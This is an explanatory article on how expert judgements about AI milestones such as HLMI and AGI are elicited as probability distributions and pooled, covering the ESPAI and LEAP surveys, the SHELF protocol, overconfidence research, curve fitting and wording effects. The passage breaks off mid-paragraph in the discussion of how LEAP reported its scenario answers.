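# Expert elicitation and pooling of probability distributions for AI forecasting

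## What are elicitation and pooling, and why does AI forecasting use them?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's judgement into a probability distribution. Pooling uses a mathematical rule to combine several people's distributions into one. Risk analysts use the two together when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure, such as the year in which AI reaches a given level of ability.

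Published forecasts of such years differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. It draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that the institute surveys monthly. The research project AI Impacts surveys authors at leading AI venues in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The latest wave has a median of 2042 for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The earliest date is 2027, for a "superhuman AI researcher". It comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a November post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

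| Forecast | Date of the answers | Milestone | Assumption | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | Median 2042 |
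| ESPAI | December 2024 | Full automation of labor (FAOL): machines could take over every occupation | None stated | Median 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not, so going by the wording alone, one would expect AGI first, yet the LEAP experts date it eight years later than the ESPAI respondents date HLMI. (One difference would push AGI later, because LEAP requires a system on the market and a majority of panellists who agree that it qualifies, whereas HLMI need only be feasible.) People also disagree when the milestone is the same. Considering the same news in *Quickly,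 There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that people across the field with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different dates. Language models drafted most of that review, under the direction of researchers at the policy institute RAND.

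LEAP's 2050 date is conditional, which headlines tend to omit. The panellists first gave a probability that most of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% between those years. These figures are approximate because the medians for separate questions need not come from the same people.

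### Why ask experts for probabilities at all?

One objection to expert elicitation is that even AI researchers have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on survey methods that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology is acting on some guess about its benefits and harms, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. This argument supports asking experts much more strongly than it supports relying on their exact numbers, which AI Impacts wants readers to treat as rough estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the main account of the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting.

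A distribution is also more useful than a single date. The pooled forecast from the 2023 wave of ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. An agency that has to prepare for an early arrival needs to know about the 10% chance by 2027, which the median alone doesn't show.

The case for pooling rests on the wisdom of the crowd. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) summarise evidence from other fields that a combined forecast tends to be more accurate than a large majority of the forecasts in it. They note that the usual argument assumes independent and unbiased judgements. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, so they may well err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

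### Reading and grading a forecast

The probabilities in these surveys are subjective. Each measures how strongly one person expects something and was not calculated by counting cases. Someone who sincerely gives an event a 30% probability should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens.

For a date, one probability is not enough. The full answer is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives for each year the chance that the event has happened by then. A quantile is a point on the curve, located from the probability side: the 10% quantile is the year by which the chance has reached 10%, and the 50% quantile is the median. Suppose that three experts say how many years remain until some AI milestone:

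| Expert | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Probability of arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 40 | 30% |
| C | 20 | 50 | 150 | 3% |

B thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone arrives within 5 years, a 50% chance that it arrives within 15, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 40. The last column is read from the same curves, but here the questioner names the number of years and the expert supplies the probability. B's 30% fits the rest of the row, since 10 years lies between B's 10% quantile and B's median. A consistent expert would draw the same curve either way, but real respondents tend to give later dates when the questioner fixes the years.

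A's distribution is the most informative of the three, meaning the most concentrated. Its 10% and 90% quantiles are 8 years apart, against 35 for B and 130 for C. This doesn't show whether A is right. An expert is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so the truth should fall within a calibrated expert's 10% to 90% range about eight times in ten. An analyst can hardly test this with a single milestone. A's range ends at year 10 and C's begins at year 20, so the truth will fall outside at least one of these ranges, but that also happens to a calibrated expert about two times in ten. The analyst needs many questions with known answers to assess calibration.

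A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of comparable past cases, and forecasters normally start from one. HLMI has no past cases, and any substitute, such as the time other technologies took to mature, depends on which cases one accepts as comparable. Even for trends already under way, the starting figure can be uncertain. LEAP's panellists saw a baseline of 2% for the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, and a later version of the paper behind that number gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

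A scoring rule is a way to score a forecast once the outcome is known, and the score reflects both calibration and informativeness. The best-known rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives within 10 years, A scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, B scores 0.49 and C scores about 0.94. If it does not, A scores 0.81, B scores 0.09 and C scores 0.0009.

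The Brier score is proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. B, who believes the probability is 30%, expects a report of r to score 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r². This is lowest, and therefore best, at r = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. Lowering the report to 0.1 raises the expected score to 0.25. If the rule used the absolute difference between p and o instead of its square, B's expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r. That is smallest at r = 0, so B would do best to claim that the event is impossible. Anyone who pays experts for accuracy therefore has to choose the scoring rule carefully.

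### One expert's doubt and disagreement between experts

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of a different answer. The pooled curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Three experts who all give C's answer produce a wide pool, and so do three who each confidently name a different decade. If the analyst averages the experts' probabilities with equal weights, the variance of the pool is the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their means, so the analyst can calculate how much each source contributes.

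Murphy and colleagues broke down the variation in forecasts this way for LEAP's first three waves, attributing 49% to uncertainty within individual experts and 51% to disagreement between them. Experts disagreed sharply on some questions. For example, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. The median was 60%, which represents neither group's view. Having experts compare their reasons may help when disagreement accounts for most of the variation, but each expert's own uncertainty is harder to reduce without new evidence.

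Survey charts often show another kind of spread, which readers easily mistake for one of these. The shaded band around ESPAI's pooled curve is a confidence interval for the average respondent's view. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to any convergence in respondents' predictions.

### From a panel to a pooled distribution

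Procedures vary, but most of them follow roughly this order:

1. The analyst writes the question, with a definition of the milestone and, ideally, a rule for deciding later whether it has happened.
2. The analyst chooses the panel. This settles whose beliefs the final curve will describe.
3. The experts receive background material, such as past values of the quantity.
4. Each expert gives a few points on a CDF, either as quantiles or as probabilities for fixed years.
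5. The analyst fits a continuous curve through each expert's points.
6. In some studies the analyst also tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and uses the results to weight or correct them.
7. A pooling rule turns the individual curves into one, and the choice of rule can move the result a good deal.
8. When outcomes become known, the analyst scores the forecasts.

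Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the arithmetic in the middle of this list requires judgement, both in fitting the curves and in aggregating them. ESPAI's analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities, to each person's three answers and then take the mean of all the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points exactly. And if a respondent's last answer is, say, a 30% chance within 50 years, the shape of the curve alone determines where that person's median falls.

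The word "median" can also mislead, because it refers to different quantities in different surveys. ESPAI's 2047, from the 2023 wave, is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. LEAP's 2050 is the median of the experts' individual medians. With A, B and C, the LEAP method gives 15 years, and it would still give 15 if C's median were 500 years.

### How ESPAI and LEAP work

According to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. For the first two surveys, the team invited authors from two venues. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues in the previous year, some 20,000 people. It kept the invitation vague, mentioning "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, and it paid respondents. About 15% replied in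 2023. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied (10%), and the analysts then removed those invited by mistake. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, which is why 1,714 people forecast the timing of HLMI in 2023 and only 774 forecast that of FAOL. Every answer about timing consists of three numbers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

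Low response rates bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. AI Impacts looked up details of non-respondents in 2023 and found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI sooner, so their underrepresentation makes the pooled date a little too late. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the six venues. Over the four waves, the HLMI median went from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042. (Portfolio prints 2059 for 2022, where Grace and colleagues have 2060.) Each wave is a new sample, so these shifts could partly reflect who was surveyed rather than changes of opinion, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues held much the same opinions as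 the rest.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from four communities (computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy), alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The researchers picked experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and they reweight the answers to match the group they set out to sample. For numerical questions, panellists usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, with written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Each question has criteria for settling it, and part of the pay depends on accuracy under a proper scoring rule, whereas ESPAI pays for participation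 alone. Some questions can be settled within months, and the institute hopes to learn whether people who do well on those also hold distinctive views about 2040. The AGI question is harder to settle because the answer depends on a future vote of the panel itself.

Because the panel's membership is stable, the institute can track how each member's answers change. In spring 2026 it repeated a first-wave question about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among the experts who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of these experts, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

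## How is a probability distribution drawn out of one expert?

ESPAI and LEAP use questionnaires to collect three numbers per question from each respondent. Risk analysts with more time have a facilitator question each expert and challenge the answers. A leading protocol for this is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes it through a workshop O'Hagan ran in July 2014, where five specialists forecast how common long-term illness would be among people aged 85 and over in the UK in 2035. In SHELF, each expert works privately before conferring with the others. The private steps would also suit someone forecasting an AI milestone alone.

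### The steps of an individual elicitation

The facilitator needs to define the quantity so that everyone reads it the same way. In the workshop, the quantity was the percentage change in the rate of illness per thousand people. Good data already existed on the 2012 rate and the future population, so the experts only had to judge how the rate would change.

AI abilities are harder to define. In a chapter for the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills, Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project asked computer scientists in 2021 whether AI could answer the questions in a test of adult skills, given a year of development and $1 million. Some judged whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others judged the broad ability that the questions seemed to represent. The project then wrote an explanation of what the test measures, with sample questions. This helped,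 but some misunderstandings still had to be cleared up in group discussion. For a forecast, the definition should also state what evidence would later show whether the forecast was right.

**Briefing the expert.** People judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic), so experts rely on recent evidence and their own work. SHELF counters this with a dossier of the relevant evidence, which the experts read and add to before the session and can consult during it. Experts also need practice in giving probabilities. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote elicitation, it emailed detailed instructions, but the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not fully understood them.

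**The facilitator asks for plausible bounds.** The expert names a lowest and a highest value, and would be very surprised by anything outside them. Suppose expert B from the earlier example says 1 year and 100 years. The facilitator asks B to imagine a report that the milestone took 105 years. The upper bound can stay if B would suspect an error in the report, but it has to be raised if B would find the report believable.

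**The expert gives the median, then the quartiles.** B next gives a median, say 15 years, so that the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after then. O'Hagan argues that the bounds do little harm to the median because they pull it in opposite directions. The quartiles, perhaps 9 and 25 years, split each half into two equally likely parts. To check them, B can compare a bet that pays a prize if the milestone arrives before year 9 with one that pays the same prize if it arrives after year 25. B should have no preference between the two.

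**The expert should see the fitted curve and have a chance to revise their answers.** A fitted curve implies things that the expert never stated. In the workshop, O'Hagan fitted a symmetrical curve to the group's final answers, and the experts rejected it because their view was lopsided. The next curve ruled out any fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. O'Hagan pointed this out, and the experts decided that they could ignore that possibility. The session itself should include time for revision. The OECD project invited its experts to change their survey answers after a meeting and none did, though many had said during the meeting how they would change them. ESPAI respondents type numbers into text boxes and, as Adamczewski points out, never see the curves that the analysts fit to those numbers.

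### Overconfidence and anchoring

When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically does only about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008). They asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university. People were about as overconfident on their own subject as on the other one. Their ranges on their own subject were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

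People are particularly overconfident when they estimate unfamiliar quantities. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked 100 psychology students for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it 49% of the time for things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, but only 29% of the time for things they had not, such as the area of Singapore. The students gave wider ranges for the unfamiliar quantities, but not nearly wide enough. A written warning against overconfidence raised the 29% only to 38%. Forecasts about a machine that outperforms people at every task presumably resemble the unfamiliar case, since no one has seen such a machine.

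Part of the problem may lie in the task rather than in the experts. O'Hagan suggests that researchers may unconsciously pick test questions with surprising answers. A post on the forum LessWrong co-written by Mandelkern points out that when people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, they are overconfident on hard tests but underconfident on easy ones. Ranges, by contrast, are almost never too wide. One exception is an experiment by Budescu and Du, in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide.

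People also find it hard to tell one high level of confidence from another. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it illustrates why SHELF describes an expert's uncertainty with quartiles instead of 5% and 95% quantiles. ESPAI's 10% and 90% quantiles lie between these two choices.

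Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Block and Harper retell, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65. O'Hagan found a similar effect when about 180 course participants judged the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 8 million. Those who considered 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both thresholds.

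A popular theory holds that anchoring is also what makes ranges too narrow, because experts settle on a best guess and then don't move far enough away from it. If so, asking for the bounds first should help. The evidence for this is weak:

- Block and Harper found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Students who had to write down their own best guess first were less overconfident than those who gave only a range, and seeing another student's guess did not have the same benefit.
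- Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, varied the order in three experiments with 550 online participants, and it made no difference to calibration. Best guesses that came last were closer to the truth in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

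These participants were not experts, and no facilitator challenged their bounds. Still, an analyst shouldn't rely on question order to correct overconfidence.

Asking for each bound separately seems to help more. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave both bounds in answer to a single question, and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question for each bound.

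### Four ways of asking

The table shows how B could express much the same belief in four formats.

| Method | B's answer | Bias it is meant to reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15, 90% within 40 | Anchoring on values the analyst suggests | Outer quantiles tend to be too close together |
| Fixed values | Within 10 years: 30% | Overconfidence in naming extreme values | The years in the question act as anchors |
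| Roulette, with ten chips | One chip on 0–5 years, four on 5–15, four on 15–40, one on later | Overconfidence from neglecting unlikely values | The choice of bins affects the answer |
| Four-step interval | Lowest 5, highest 40, best guess 15, confidence 80% | Overconfidence from having to match a preset confidence level | Experts' ranges have different confidence levels |

Tversky and Kahneman compared the first two methods. One group gave 10% and 90% quantiles for various quantities, and the true values fell between them 52% of the time instead of 80%. A second group received the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was above the true value. Events they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so their probabilities were too close to even odds. Naming the values in advance can thus replace overconfidence with underconfidence. SHELF does not allow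 fixed values in the private round because they would anchor the experts, but ESPAI uses them for half its respondents.

The evidence on the roulette method conflicts. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had people assign a probability to every interval in the full range of possible outcomes. The resulting 90% ranges were wider than the ranges people stated directly, and contained the truth more often. Haran and colleagues concluded that the format makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise neglect. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that people may instead put some probability in a bin just because it is there, so they measured everyone's confidence in the same way, whether or not they had filled in bins. In one of their ten preregistered studies, American football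 fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then spread probabilities over eight bins, and all rated their confidence, judged how likely they were to be within five points, and chose whether to bet on it. Across the ten studies, filling in the bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

The reason the range became wider matters even to an analyst who only wants a well-calibrated curve. If people assign probability to bins just because they are there, the width depends on which bins the analyst offers. O'Hagan saw signs of this when he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. The category "less than 60" received an average probability of 7.7%, but when he split it in two, the parts received a total of 10.4%. For an AI milestone, adding a few bins after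 2100 could shift the forecast later.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) introduced the four-step interval question, in which the expert first chooses a range and then, in the fourth step, says how likely it is to contain the truth. There is little evidence from real specialists, but in this research 45 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Over three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggest that the fourth step helps, with an effect of 0.61 standard deviations. But with so few experts, the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be negligible.

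Experts can also avoid naming numbers. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* presents a computerised tool that works out a range consistent with people's repeated choices. In four experiments, it greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight procedures that ask for estimates directly. For an important forecast, it makes sense to use two formats with the same expert, as Hartley (2020) recommends in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, and to discuss any discrepancy.

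### Fitting a curve to three answers

All these formats give the analyst only a few points, so the analyst has to fit a curve to fill in the rest. ESPAI's gamma curves have only two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so two of the answers determine the whole curve. The curve that fits B's 10% chance within 5 years and 50% chance within 15 reaches 90% at about 34 years, whereas B said 40.

The analyst therefore looks for the curve closest to the three points, and needs a loss function to measure closeness. Earlier analyses of ESPAI added up the squared errors (p − q)², where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's probability for the same year. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 wave, when the gamma curve did not fit all three points well, it tended to pass close to two of them and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent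 gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error led to extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

Squared error allows this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points the same anywhere on the scale. Moving from 90% to 99.98% costs about 0.01, as does moving from 50% to 60%. Yet the first change raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one, a factor of 777 by Adamczewski's calculation, while the second raises them from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

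−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The log loss is lowest when q, the fitted curve's probability, equals p, the expert's. It rises by 0.02 if the expert says 50% and the curve gives 60%, but by 0.53, about 26 times as much, if the expert says 90% and the curve gives 99.98%. As q approaches 100%, the loss grows without limit unless the expert was certain too. A curve fitted this way therefore cannot treat an expert's remaining 10% of doubt as negligible, though a gamma curve will still miss some of the points. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. He knows of no strong argument for imposing the gamma or any other family on these forecasts.

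Changing the loss function or the family of curves hardly moved the pooled curve, which is the survey's headline result. Adamczewski notes that most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the explanation may be that ESPAI averages probabilities. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. A pooling rule that works with odds would be more sensitive to such errors. The fit also matters more when an analyst uses one person's curve on its own, as they must when the panel is small.

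### When the answer may be "never"

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so fitting one assumes that the milestone is certain to happen eventually. An expert may doubt this, because some tasks might remain beyond machines or always be cheaper for people to do, and a catastrophe or a lasting ban could end the research. ESPAI excludes some of these possibilities by asking about feasibility and, for HLMI, assuming that science continues without disruption, but either milestone could still turn out to be impossible.

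An expert who sees a 60% chance that the milestone ever arrives can't answer a quantile question that asks for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, because there is no such year. ESPAI's raw answers for 2023 suggest that some respondents had this problem. When they were asked for the number of years until a 90% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 100 and 85% of answers were 500 or less, but the mean was about a million. A few enormous answers must account for this, and some may have been attempts to write "never".

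An expert who doubts that a milestone will ever happen can still give probabilities for fixed years, but fitting a curve that must reach 100% hides that doubt. Suppose an expert gives the milestone a 24% chance within 10 years, 38% within 20 and 52% within 40, and a 40% chance of never happening. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.65 and a scale of 102 years closely fits the first three answers, giving 24%, 36% and 52%. But the curve reaches 78% by year 100 and 90% at about year 170, although the expert would never go above 60%. Checking the curve against those three answers alone would not expose the error, and a more flexible curve would have the same fault if it also had to reach 100%.

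The remedy is to ask separately whether the milestone will happen at all and, if so, when. LEAP does this for AGI, with 2100 as the cut-off. In this example, the fitted curve levels off at 60% once it is multiplied by the probability that the milestone happens.

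## How much do answers depend on the wording of the question?

Small changes in a question can move an AI forecast by decades. AI Impacts randomly assigns different versions of its questions to ESPAI respondents, which lets it measure some of these effects. The groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

### Years or probabilities

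ESPAI's two response formats describe the same curve, so they should produce the same forecast. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only for a horizon of 40 years. These are the raw answers, which Adamczewski published (see table), so curve fitting did not cause the difference.

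| Milestone | Format | 10% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Respondent names the years | 5 years | 20 years |
| HLMI | Respondent gives probabilities for fixed years | 10 years | 40 years |
| FAOL | Respondent names the years | 40 years | 70 years |
| FAOL | Respondent gives probabilities for fixed years | 50 years | More than 50 years |

When a survey asks for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by fixed years, the forecast time until HLMI is twice as long at both probability levels as when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years. Grace and colleagues get the same ratio after fitting and averaging the curves, with 34 years for fixed years and 17 for fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. AI Impacts would have published a date of about 2040 if it had used only fixed probabilities, or about 2057 if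 it had used only fixed years.

The effect on FAOL is harder to measure. At the 10% level the formats differ by 10 years, which is proportionally much less than for HLMI. The formats can't be compared at the 50% level because the longest horizon offered was 50 years, and the median probability at that horizon was only 10%. Forecasts for single occupations can differ more. When asked about retail salespeople, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 50% that machines could take over the job by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

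Asking about fixed years led to later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and nobody has fully explained why. It seems to shift the whole probability curve later, which does not fit well with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that asking about fixed values pulls probabilities towards 50%. That bias would raise the low probabilities people give for early years, but for HLMI the fixed-years group gave lower ones. Its median for 10 years was 10%, a level the group given fixed probabilities had reached at 5 years.

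### Tasks or occupations

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has one question about when machines will be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and another about when they will be able to take over every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). An occupation is a complex task or a collection of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In all four waves of the survey, respondents put FAOL more than half a century later.

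| Wave | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Even the smallest of these gaps is about three times as large as the 19-year shift in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024. According to Portfolio, the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute.

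The questions also differ in what respondents did before answering. Before forecasting FAOL, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when machines could do it. This may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Someone who reads "every task" without such preparation may think of ordinary tasks.

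Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This should make HLMI forecasts earlier, but it can hardly account for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. When Adamczewski reproduced the original method, the pooled FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve had passed 50%. If respondents see the two milestones as the same event, the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI without one. A 20% chance of FAOL would then mean that respondents put the chance of no disruption at 40% or less. It is hard to believe that people who also expect rapid progress think a major disruption of science is more likely than not within three decades.

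Respondents may also reject the argument that the two milestones are nearly equivalent. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers behind LEAP, has said that people can reasonably dispute it. They may think of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as also requiring judgement about which tasks to do. If so, their answers to the two questions are consistent, but their HLMI date refers to a weaker milestone than the definition of HLMI suggests.

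A third question in the 2023 survey asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating their answers at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date. The extrapolation ignores any acceleration, which makes its estimate too late, but it also covers one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

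Articles that cite the survey often give only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap and call it a framing effect, but they describe HLMI as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person. That isn't ESPAI's definition, and it sets such a low bar for HLMI that FAOL would be expected to come later anyway.

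Adamczewski would rather publish one curve that gives both questions equal weight, which stops readers from picking the date they prefer. With his other changes to the method, this curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. But if the two groups had different milestones in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest known effect concerns a very unlikely event, human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute published a survey by Karger and colleagues in 2023 that asked how likely this was, and Bouchard (2025) gives the results in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for a chance of "1 in X" and gave examples of other unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by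 a factor of 750,000.

The number format and the examples both changed, so the comparison can't show how much the format contributed. One of the examples was the chance of being killed by lightning, 1 in 300,000. Such examples could teach people what small probabilities look like, but they could also act as anchors and lower the answers. Neither figure is obviously the respondents' real belief.

This matters to ESPAI because it also asks for percentages. Its median for outcomes like human extinction was 5% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends the 5% in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents entered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about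 the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. She also points out that only one study has found the "1 in X" effect, and that answers in that format are not necessarily more reliable than percentages.

The argument about rounding assumes that people start with a number and then fit it to the format. It is weaker if they only come up with a number when asked. The respondents in the institute's survey also had a median of 5% in the percentage format, so the same argument implies that their answers could not have fallen as far as they did. Grace's stronger point is that one result is too little to discredit the survey. It is also unclear whether people with a strongly quantitative education would show the effect.

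ESPAI tested the effect of wording by giving respondents one of three versions of a question about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The first version was general, the second specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI systems, and the third set a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general version but 10% for one of the narrower versions. This is inconsistent, since the general version includes everything the narrower ones cover. The inconsistency may be slight, because people favour round numbers and a small shift can move a median from 5% to 10%. In 2024 the mean was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three together, so the versions can't have differed much on average that year.

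Those versions all asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show how changing the number format would affect answers. For AI dates, that effect would matter most at the ends of the curve. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, and a respondent who types 0% might mean 1 in 300 or 1 in a million.

### A share of the panel or a probability

The dispute over LEAP concerns answers that were reported as a different quantity from the one the question asked for. The first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities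 of the scenarios themselves, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

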